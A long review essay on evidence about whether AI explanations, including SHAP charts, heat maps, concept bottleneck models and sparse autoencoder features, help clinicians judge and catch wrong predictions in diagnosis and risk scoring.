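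Some studies that found no effect were unlikely to detect one. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with explanations shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although the doctors trusted the highlighted text most. But they only had to choose among three diagnoses, and they were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, leaving little room for a difference to appear. No one worked without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations were better than none.

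The remaining disagreement between studies probably has at least three sources. Studies differ in whether doctors can check the answer by looking, how much the doctors know, and whether they decide before seeing the AI's output.

### Where a doctor can look

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check an answer. If so, heat maps should help most when the finding is visible at one spot. This fits the results of Senoner and colleagues, whose radiologists gained 4.7 points from heat maps. But we can't tell from the average how much of the gain came from looking at the image and how much from being more willing to agree with the model.

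Bleeding inside the skull can also be seen on a scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each read 50 head CT scans without AI, with plain predictions and with annotations drawn on the scan. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases. With correct annotated advice, the odds of a right answer were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At those odds, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. This compares correct advice with no advice, so it doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the prediction.

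Clinicians in the trial also lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The 100-patient example shows how that can happen. If the AI is right in 80 cases, a doctor who accepts 70% of its answers rejects 24 correct ones and gets 9.6 of those patients wrong. The same doctor accepts 14 wrong answers and so gets 8.4 patients wrong whom they would have got right alone. At 85% acceptance, rejecting correct answers leads to 4.8 errors and accepting wrong ones leads to 10.2. Which problem is more serious therefore depends on how much clinicians already trust the software. Yesil reports no significant saving in reading time with correct annotations, perhaps because checking them took effort.

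A dermatologist can see whether a mole has the irregular border the software describes, but has to judge whether that border means cancer. Two related studies had different results on whether explanations help with this diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust but did not make them more accurate than predictions alone did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists averaged 86.3% accuracy with explanations and 84.0% with predictions alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be too small for a doctor to notice.

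Checking a prediction by eye is harder when it is a number, because no single part of an ultrasound image shows that a fetus is 30 weeks old. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the ten clinicians mentioned earlier each estimated the length of pregnancy from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, then with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images of fetuses of known age. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop could be due to chance or practice.

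Nicolson and colleagues also measured "appropriate reliance", which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's own and ignoring it when it is further away. Clinicians did this for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. Individual clinicians responded very differently. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, so they seem to have had some sense of whether the explanations helped them. Their confidence rose slightly on average.

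The strongest hint that explanations can make clinicians more selective about which predictions they trust comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, which doctors sometimes recognise from a patient's face. After a wrong prediction, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without. Both differences favour explanations, but the study had too few participants to be sure of either.

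### Risk scores and treatment advice

The man in the high-dependency unit has a 50% risk score with no image for a clinician to inspect, and few studies test predictions like his. Of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies, 29 used images or video and only three concerned triage or risk. Images are convenient for researchers because someone can establish the right answer, whereas one patient's outcome can't show whether a risk score was right.

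The best evidence on Shapley charts comes from people who check financial transactions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of computing Shapley values with a control condition that had no explanation. Thirty-seven analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. They saw a score, a bar chart of the features and short reasons in words, much as a doctor would. Most cases concerned fraud or credit, though one dataset covered pregnancy risks.

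None of the eight versions made the analysts more accurate, but the explanations made them more confident. The usual technical tests of an explanation, including tests of faithfulness, poorly predicted how clear people found it or how confident it made them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Unlike a fraud reviewer with a file, a doctor can go and examine the patient, and a chart that prompts the doctor to do so may have an effect that an experiment on a screen can't detect. Still, the finding makes it less likely that a better formula for the bars would improve decisions.

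In 2023 Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use software that recommended treatments for sepsis. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI. But the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or postponing another, which the researchers called negotiation. Counting each recommendation as either accepted or rejected would therefore misdescribe much of what they did.

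Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where doctors looked when the advice was dangerous. In a simulation suite with a mannequin, 19 intensive care physicians prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, the same kind of drug as in the man's case, for patients with sepsis. They then saw an invented AI recommendation, either safe or extreme enough to be unsafe, and could change their prescriptions. The recommendation came with four explanations, one of them a feature-importance chart.

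The physicians did notice the unsafe advice, looking at the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. But nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so they seem to have rejected the worst advice mostly by comparing the dose with what they knew. For fluids, the distances were similar.

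The study's design limits what it can show about explanations. For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them could not have exposed the unsafe dose. Every physician saw explanations, so there was no group without them for comparison. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at the explanations.

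Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong recommendations made clinicians' choices worse. Of the treatment studies, it comes closest to a fair test.

A direct test for the man's unit would use patients like him. Some would be on adrenaline, making the 50% prediction too high for a reason a doctor could work out. Others would have a leaking bowel, and for them 50% would be about right or too low. Half the doctors would see the bar chart and half only the number. The chart would succeed if doctors who saw it lowered their estimates more for the first group than for the second. None of the experiments described here did this.

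### Experience

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms were, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A reliable model in a hospital would build trust in the same way, and its mistakes would be more surprising because they would be rarer.

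Explanations tend to help people who know less, provided the advice is right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study in which annotations on chest X-rays clearly helped internal medicine and emergency doctors and helped radiologists only slightly, presumably because radiologists needed less help finding the abnormality. But non-radiologists are also less able to tell when an annotation marks something normal. Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same test as their physicians, and the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

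Jackson and colleagues found no consistent link between expertise and benefit from AI support. The support helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Two studies found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but had no effect for less expert clinicians. In one, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. Nicolson and colleagues also found that years of practice did not predict which of their ten clinicians would benefit, but the sample was too small to rule out a link.

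Xu and colleagues report that the people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate without it, and they worry that those who need help most are the easiest to mislead. Evidence from mammogram readers supports this, but Xu and colleagues' measure exaggerates the pattern for physicians. They classified people as deferential if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong, so a physician who knew little dermatology could be counted as deferential after ignoring the AI and giving different wrong answers.

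### Who commits first

Xu and colleagues tested Hatherley and colleagues' suggestion that doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Half of their participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. The others saw the advice from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

By the second answer, both groups were about equally accurate overall, but people who saw the AI first did worse when it was wrong. Among physicians, the written explanation was the most harmful kind of support to show early. The share whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the explanation came first than when it came second, the largest increase for any kind of support. That measure is flawed, but the comparison is still informative because the flaw applied to both groups. It also weakens the claim that the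 physicians were resilient, since much of their resilience may have come from having already written down an answer.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that found the opposite. Suggestions improved accuracy when they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Both findings could be right, because a doctor who has committed to an answer may be slower to accept advice, good or bad. If asking doctors to commit first lowered their acceptance from 85% to 70% for right and wrong advice alike, they would give 3 fewer correct answers in 100 with the AI that is right 80 times in 100, and 1.5 more with the one that is right 50 times. A hospital can tell which case applies only if it has measured the accuracy of both the model and its own doctors.

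## Whether features in clinical terms make predictions easier to check

Many of the explanations in these experiments were hard to check piece by piece. A coloured patch over the collarbone doesn't name a finding, and "lactate +15" names a result the doctor has already seen. Suppose instead that the man's 50% came with two findings, "blood pressure falling despite fluids" and "urine output dropping". The doctor could check both at the bedside within minutes, and would have reason to doubt the prediction if either was false.

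Naming clinical features would also make predictions from images easier to check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* points out that the highlighted part of a mole may contain both a suspicious feature and a surgeon's pen mark. If the explanation correctly named a feature, such as an irregular border, clinicians would know which of the two the model had used.

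A doctor who checks findings in this way assumes that each name matches what the model detected, that the finding affected the prediction, and that a prediction based on true findings is likely to be right. Researchers have tried three ways to build such explanations, and each has its own drawbacks.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes replacing the black box with a model simple enough to read, such as a short points score or the graphs in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model works. If a deterioration score only adds up points, the man's doctor can subtract the points for lactate to get exactly what the score would be with a normal lactate. The SHAP chart did not allow this. Grote compares this approach with post hoc explanation and with relying on a model's proven reliability, and considers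 it the most promising of the three.

The main dispute is whether readability reduces accuracy. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, especially for data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as laboratory results. The pneumonia project of the 1990s may be a counterexample, since neural networks clearly beat the simpler method on one dataset.

Images are harder because a single pixel has no clinical meaning, so no short formula over pixels would make sense to a doctor. The melanoma paper says that readable models for skin images need experts to supply the concepts and often perform worse. It cites a 2022 review in which only two of 29 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer used models that were readable by design.

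A readable model is also in clinical terms only to the extent that its inputs are. If the inputs are hourly blood pressures and fluid volumes, the doctor will see points for each of those, but not for "blood pressure falling despite fluids" unless the developers made that an input.

### Models that must go through named findings

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. It first detects findings, called concepts, in an image or record and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It then predicts the outcome from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a model that misidentifies a sparrow's species because it missed the stripes on the bird's chest. When the user marks "striped chest" as present, the model corrects its answer.

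For the man in the high-dependency unit, such a model might start from odds of 1 to 9, a 10% risk. Falling blood pressure despite fluids multiplies the odds by 6 and low urine output multiplies them by 1.5, bringing them to even, a 50% risk. If the doctor finds that a faulty sensor caused the apparent fall in pressure, they can switch that finding off, and the odds become 1.5 to 9, a 14% risk.

The list of findings can be less complete than it looks. If developers train both parts together, the detector may learn to pass on extra information through the exact scores, so that 0.71 for "low urine output" means something different from 0.74. This is called leakage. Training the parts separately, as Bogani and colleagues did, avoids much of it, but then the model can't use anything outside the list, which may lower its accuracy.

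Someone also has to label the findings in the training data. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) notes that this takes experts a lot of effort, that only a small fraction of skin images have such labels, and that the label formats are poorly standardised. One widely used collection, SkinCon, covers 48 concepts, but the model built on it in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used only the 22 that appeared in at least 50 images.

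Some findings in hospital records would need less labelling than others. Software can work out from the readings whether blood pressure fell after a litre of fluid, but it can identify a rigid abdomen only if somebody examined the patient and recorded the result.

### Features found inside a trained model

Sparse autoencoders need no labels in advance. They are applied to a trained prediction model, which represents each patient internally as a long list of numbers that have no clear meaning on their own. The autoencoder converts this list into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one patient, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

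Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, use a standard version. If h is the model's internal state, the encoding step is

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc},\; K)$$

and the reconstruction step is

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

In this case h has 384 numbers. The encoder turns them into 3,072 scores, one per feature, keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stores a pattern of 384 numbers for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's pattern by its score, then adds the results and a constant to get ĥ. Training adjusts the W and b values to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

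With four features and K = 2, for example, scores of 0.2, 2.1, 0.1 and 1.4 would become 0, 2.1, 0 and 1.4. The reconstruction would be 2.1 times the second feature's pattern plus 1.4 times the fourth's, plus the constant.

A person or a language model names each feature after it has been found, by looking at the patients in whom it is most active and describing what they have in common. Sainsbury and colleagues found one feature that responds to high troponin (a sign of heart damage) together with a high white cell count, and another that responds to the mix of sedatives typical of patients on ventilators.

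*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* adapts sparse autoencoders to data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each feature can draw on only a few of about 135 recorded variables and is active only during certain periods, which the researchers call islands. A separate network selects the features that matter most for each patient's prediction. One feature combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and a language model named it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". A doctor can confirm each of these changes, so the feature comes close to what is needed to make predictions easier to check.

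The features look clinical partly because the researchers rewarded them during training for drawing their variables from a single organ system. The reward raised the share of features with at least two variables from the same system from 36.9% to 91.9%. But in one comparison, features trained without the reward scored higher on the main test of faithfulness (0.184 against 0.149), so features that fit medical categories may describe the model slightly less well.

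### What the features leave out

A short list of features is easier to read, but to be useful it must keep most of the information in the model's representation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images and recovered up to 87.8% of the original representation's performance with ten features.

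The 87.8% figure overstates how much the ten features preserved, because guessing already scores 0.5 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models. The original representation scored 0.907, so the ten features scored about 0.80 and kept about 73% of its advantage over guessing. The tasks were also about anatomy, and the dataset excluded scans showing disease. The result shows that a few features can largely capture which body parts are in a scan, but not that they can capture what is wrong with the patient.

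Sainsbury and colleagues tested predictions of death, for which the choice of time window mattered a lot. Near the end of a hospital stay, the record may contain orders for comfort care, which nearly reveal the outcome, so a fair test uses only the early part of the record. The table compares the sparse features, the original representation and a simple count of the events in the record.

| Patients and time window | Sparse features | Original representation | Simple counts |
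|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Intensive care (eICU), first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Outpatients, first year, death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

On the fair windows, the sparse features did worse than the representation they came from, and in two of the three cases they also did worse than event counts. They looked better than that representation on the whole record. The outpatient result rests on only 41 deaths, and Sainsbury and colleagues used simple prediction methods that might not suit both kinds of input equally well.

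This loss would not make the hospital's predictions worse, because the original model would still produce them and the features would only explain them. But it means an explanation built from the features can leave out much of the model's information about a patient.

Sparse features may be more useful to researchers and auditors. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,285 features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and found 397 that were associated with diseases patients developed one to four years later. About 74% of these associations were replicated at a second site. Some features respond to tubes, drains and traces of surgery, so an auditor could use them to check whether a model relies on signs of treatment, as the pneumothorax models relied on chest drains.

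The imaging features would be harder to use for checking one patient's prediction, because nearly half of the high-risk ones described findings that radiologists did not consistently mention in their reports. A doctor who looked for such a finding in the report would often have nothing to compare the feature with.

### What four clinicians preferred

Temporal Island also tested whether clinicians like explanations built from such features. For each of 50 patients, a language model wrote two short explanations of the predicted risk of death. Both drew on the full table of the patient's readings. One also used the five most important sparse features with their names, and the other used the 75 readings that Integrated Gradients scored highest. Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two without knowing which was which, although they saw the source material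 before judging faithfulness. A second language model made the same comparisons.

| Which explanation… | Specialists' majority: sparse features / attribution / tie | Language model: sparse features / attribution / tie |
|---|---|---|
| …better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| …is more useful for deciding next steps? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| …is more faithful to its source? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

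Clinicians preferred the sparse features on the first two questions, but mostly, it seems, because of the names. When the researchers removed the names and kept the variables, times and scores, the language-model judge split 24 to 23 on the first question. When they instead had a language model group the Integrated Gradients readings into concepts for each patient, those explanations won 39 to 11, so the shared set of features was not needed to produce concepts that read well.

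The specialists also agreed with each other on individual patients little more often than chance, partly because some of them called many more ties than others. The overall preference for named concepts is still clear. It fits the Toronto interviewees' wish to see changes in a patient's state, and it shows that doctors find the format easier to read as medicine. On faithfulness, the answer was nearly always a tie. The researchers warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

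### Whether the names are right

The same four specialists rated 30 of the feature names and gave them average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Six names got a score of 2 or lower from at least one specialist. A common complaint was that names were too specific. For example, "Cardiogenic Shock" means shock caused by the heart, but the variables behind the feature could not distinguish between types of shock. A doctor who trusted that name might look for heart failure in a patient who was bleeding.

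The raters saw the same example patients that the language model had used to choose the names, which were the patients in whom each feature was most active. Their scores therefore show that the names fit those patients, but not how often a name would be wrong for a patient in whom the feature is only moderately active.

Some features also group things that don't belong together. One named "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" responds to severe acid build-up in the blood but also includes a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients had diabetes. A doctor who read only the name wouldn't know that the insulin entry could contribute.

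For medical images, Wesp and colleagues used a vision-language model to name 100 features from each of two image models. A separate run of the vision-language model then tried to pick the right name for each feature out of five. It was correct for 70 features from one image model and 83 from the other, where guessing would give 20. This shows that the names carry information, but the wrong options were descriptions of other features, which may be easy to reject if they concern a different part of the body. Wesp and colleagues regard checks by human experts as a key next step.

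If the hospital retrains the autoencoder, doctors may also have to learn some new feature names for the same prediction model. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained their autoencoder three times with different random starting points, only 21% of the features recurred. The Temporal Island features were more stable, with 77% of matched pairs sharing at least two of their three main variables.

A concept bottleneck model can learn the errors in human labels. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, the image collection used for Furby and colleagues' model. Among images of the same disease, annotators marked redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked redness in half of the images of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of the images of dark skin. Redness is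 harder to see on dark skin, so annotators probably missed it in many of those images.

Li and colleagues trained a model on the labels, and it reproduced the pattern on new images. A doctor who overlooks redness on dark skin would then find the same omission in the model's list of findings. Shared mistakes like this undermine the main reason for naming findings, which is that a person can notice when one is wrong.

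### Whether a named feature moves the prediction

In a concept bottleneck model, the named findings determine the output, apart from any leakage. With a sparse autoencoder, someone has to test whether a feature affects the prediction model's output, usually by switching the feature off inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

The Temporal Island researchers switched off the 26 features that their method ranked highest for each patient, which changed the predicted risk by 17 percentage points on average. Switching off 26 of the selected features in random order changed it by 10 points. The ranking is therefore informative, though the size of the random effect shows that many features matter a little.

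A second test compared their method with attribution methods by removing the most important readings from the record. The results depended heavily on what replaced those readings. When the researchers used the patient's own nearest reading, the sparse features did best on four of five prediction models. When they used the typical value for all patients, Integrated Gradients beat the sparse features on four of the five.

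Sainsbury and colleagues had less success with individual named features. Their model had learned that warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. They switched off or weakened the features that responded to a high INR, expecting this to weaken the learned link. In three of four experiments, the effect was larger than the average effect of changing the same number of random features, but it never fell outside the range of the random results. In the fourth, the effect was in the opposite direction to the random average. These results therefore don't justify telling a doctor that these features were why the model expected a high INR.

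SHAP scores might be a shortcut, since software could compute them for named features just as it does for lactate. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such scores reflect the features' causal effects, using film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained a simple classifier on the model's sparse features to tell positive reviews from negative ones and calculated SHAP scores for it. Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's output between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

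The SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of a feature's effect (0.26 and 0.28 for two kinds of classifier) and did not reliably show whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Yet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related method agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that any of them was right.

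In another test, the researchers added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only opinion word from another sentence. The attribution methods were fairly good at identifying the features affected by the added clause, scoring 0.79 where guessing scores 0.5, but they scored only 0.52 for deleted words. If this held for medical models, a doctor could learn more from such scores about findings that are present than about absent ones, even though the absence of a rigid abdomen may be the best reason to doubt a leak.

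The mismatch between SHAP scores and the effects of interventions may not hold for medical models, since film reviews are very different from intensive care data and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Some of the mismatch may also arise because the SHAP scores described the added classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A developer who used SHAP on a medical model's features in the same way would face the same difficulty.

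### When the finding is true and the prediction is wrong

Even if the names are right and the findings drive the output, confirming the findings doesn't show whether the prediction is right. One of the Temporal Island features is called "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia", meaning high lactate in a patient who needs a drug to maintain blood pressure. The man's doctor could confirm both findings, and they would still be true if adrenaline made the 50% prediction far too high.

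*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-rays, calls a correct explanation "convincing" when the advice is also correct and "misleading" when the advice is wrong. It calls a poor explanation "revealing" when the advice is wrong and "confusing" when the advice is correct. Checking the findings helps most in the revealing cases and can do harm in the misleading ones.

How useful it is to check the findings depends on how often they are true when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and the findings are true for 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones.

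| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Share of predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings confirmed | 72 | 14 | 84% |
| At least one finding false | 8 | 6 | 57% |

Confirming the findings barely changes how far the doctor should trust the prediction, which was 80% likely to be right before the check. Discovering a false finding is much more informative, but in this example the findings are true in most cases where the prediction is wrong. A finding is worth checking if it is likely to be false when the prediction is wrong. "Rigid abdomen" would be more useful to check than the lactate feature, because the man's abdomen would probably be soft if the adrenaline had raised his lactate.

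### Whether anyone caught more errors

Bogani and colleagues tested whether named findings help people reject wrong predictions, which ratings can't show. The 705 participants, all members of the public, each classified ten items. Some got no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The model was wrong about two of the ten items.

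In the first experiment, people had to spot fraudulent emails. Some saw only the model's answer, and others also saw concepts such as "time pressure". When the model was wrong, those who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. This is direct evidence that named findings can help people catch errors, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. Overall accuracy was 83% with the concepts and 81% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

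The second experiment used photographs of two species of sparrow. Seeing the concepts made people more accurate than having no help, mostly because they did better when the model was right. When it was wrong, the groups did not differ significantly. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Those who changed them correctly identified 65% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with 60% for everyone given the option, but they may have been more careful people.

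Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actively use them. Their clearest result on wrong answers doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it came from the familiar task with the vaguer concepts.

The closest test with clinicians is Furby and colleagues' study of 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten skin images using a concept bottleneck model that was right about seven of them. Using the model, the doctors were right 78% of the time. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis for 66% of images when they changed at least one concept, and for 82% when they changed none. Furby and colleagues think that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model about as much as was warranted. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the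 model's diagnosis.

The doctors made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the predicted diagnosis. Their changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the list of findings, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Developers often estimate the benefit of such corrections without involving doctors. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024), for example, imitates a clinician by replacing every detected concept with the correct one. Real doctors changed two or three concepts on the images where they changed any, and the model often gave those concepts little weight.

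All of the doctors in that study saw the concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped them catch the model's errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared explanations in dermatologists' own terms with predictions alone, but the small gain in accuracy it reports is an average over right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped when the model was wrong.

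The evidence on sparse autoencoders in medicine does not cover clinicians' decisions. The Temporal Island specialists compared paragraphs and scored names, but they did not have to decide whether to believe a prediction. Wesp and colleagues used software to judge their features, and Sainsbury and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted death. None of these studies tested whether clinicians caught more wrong predictions when they saw the named features.
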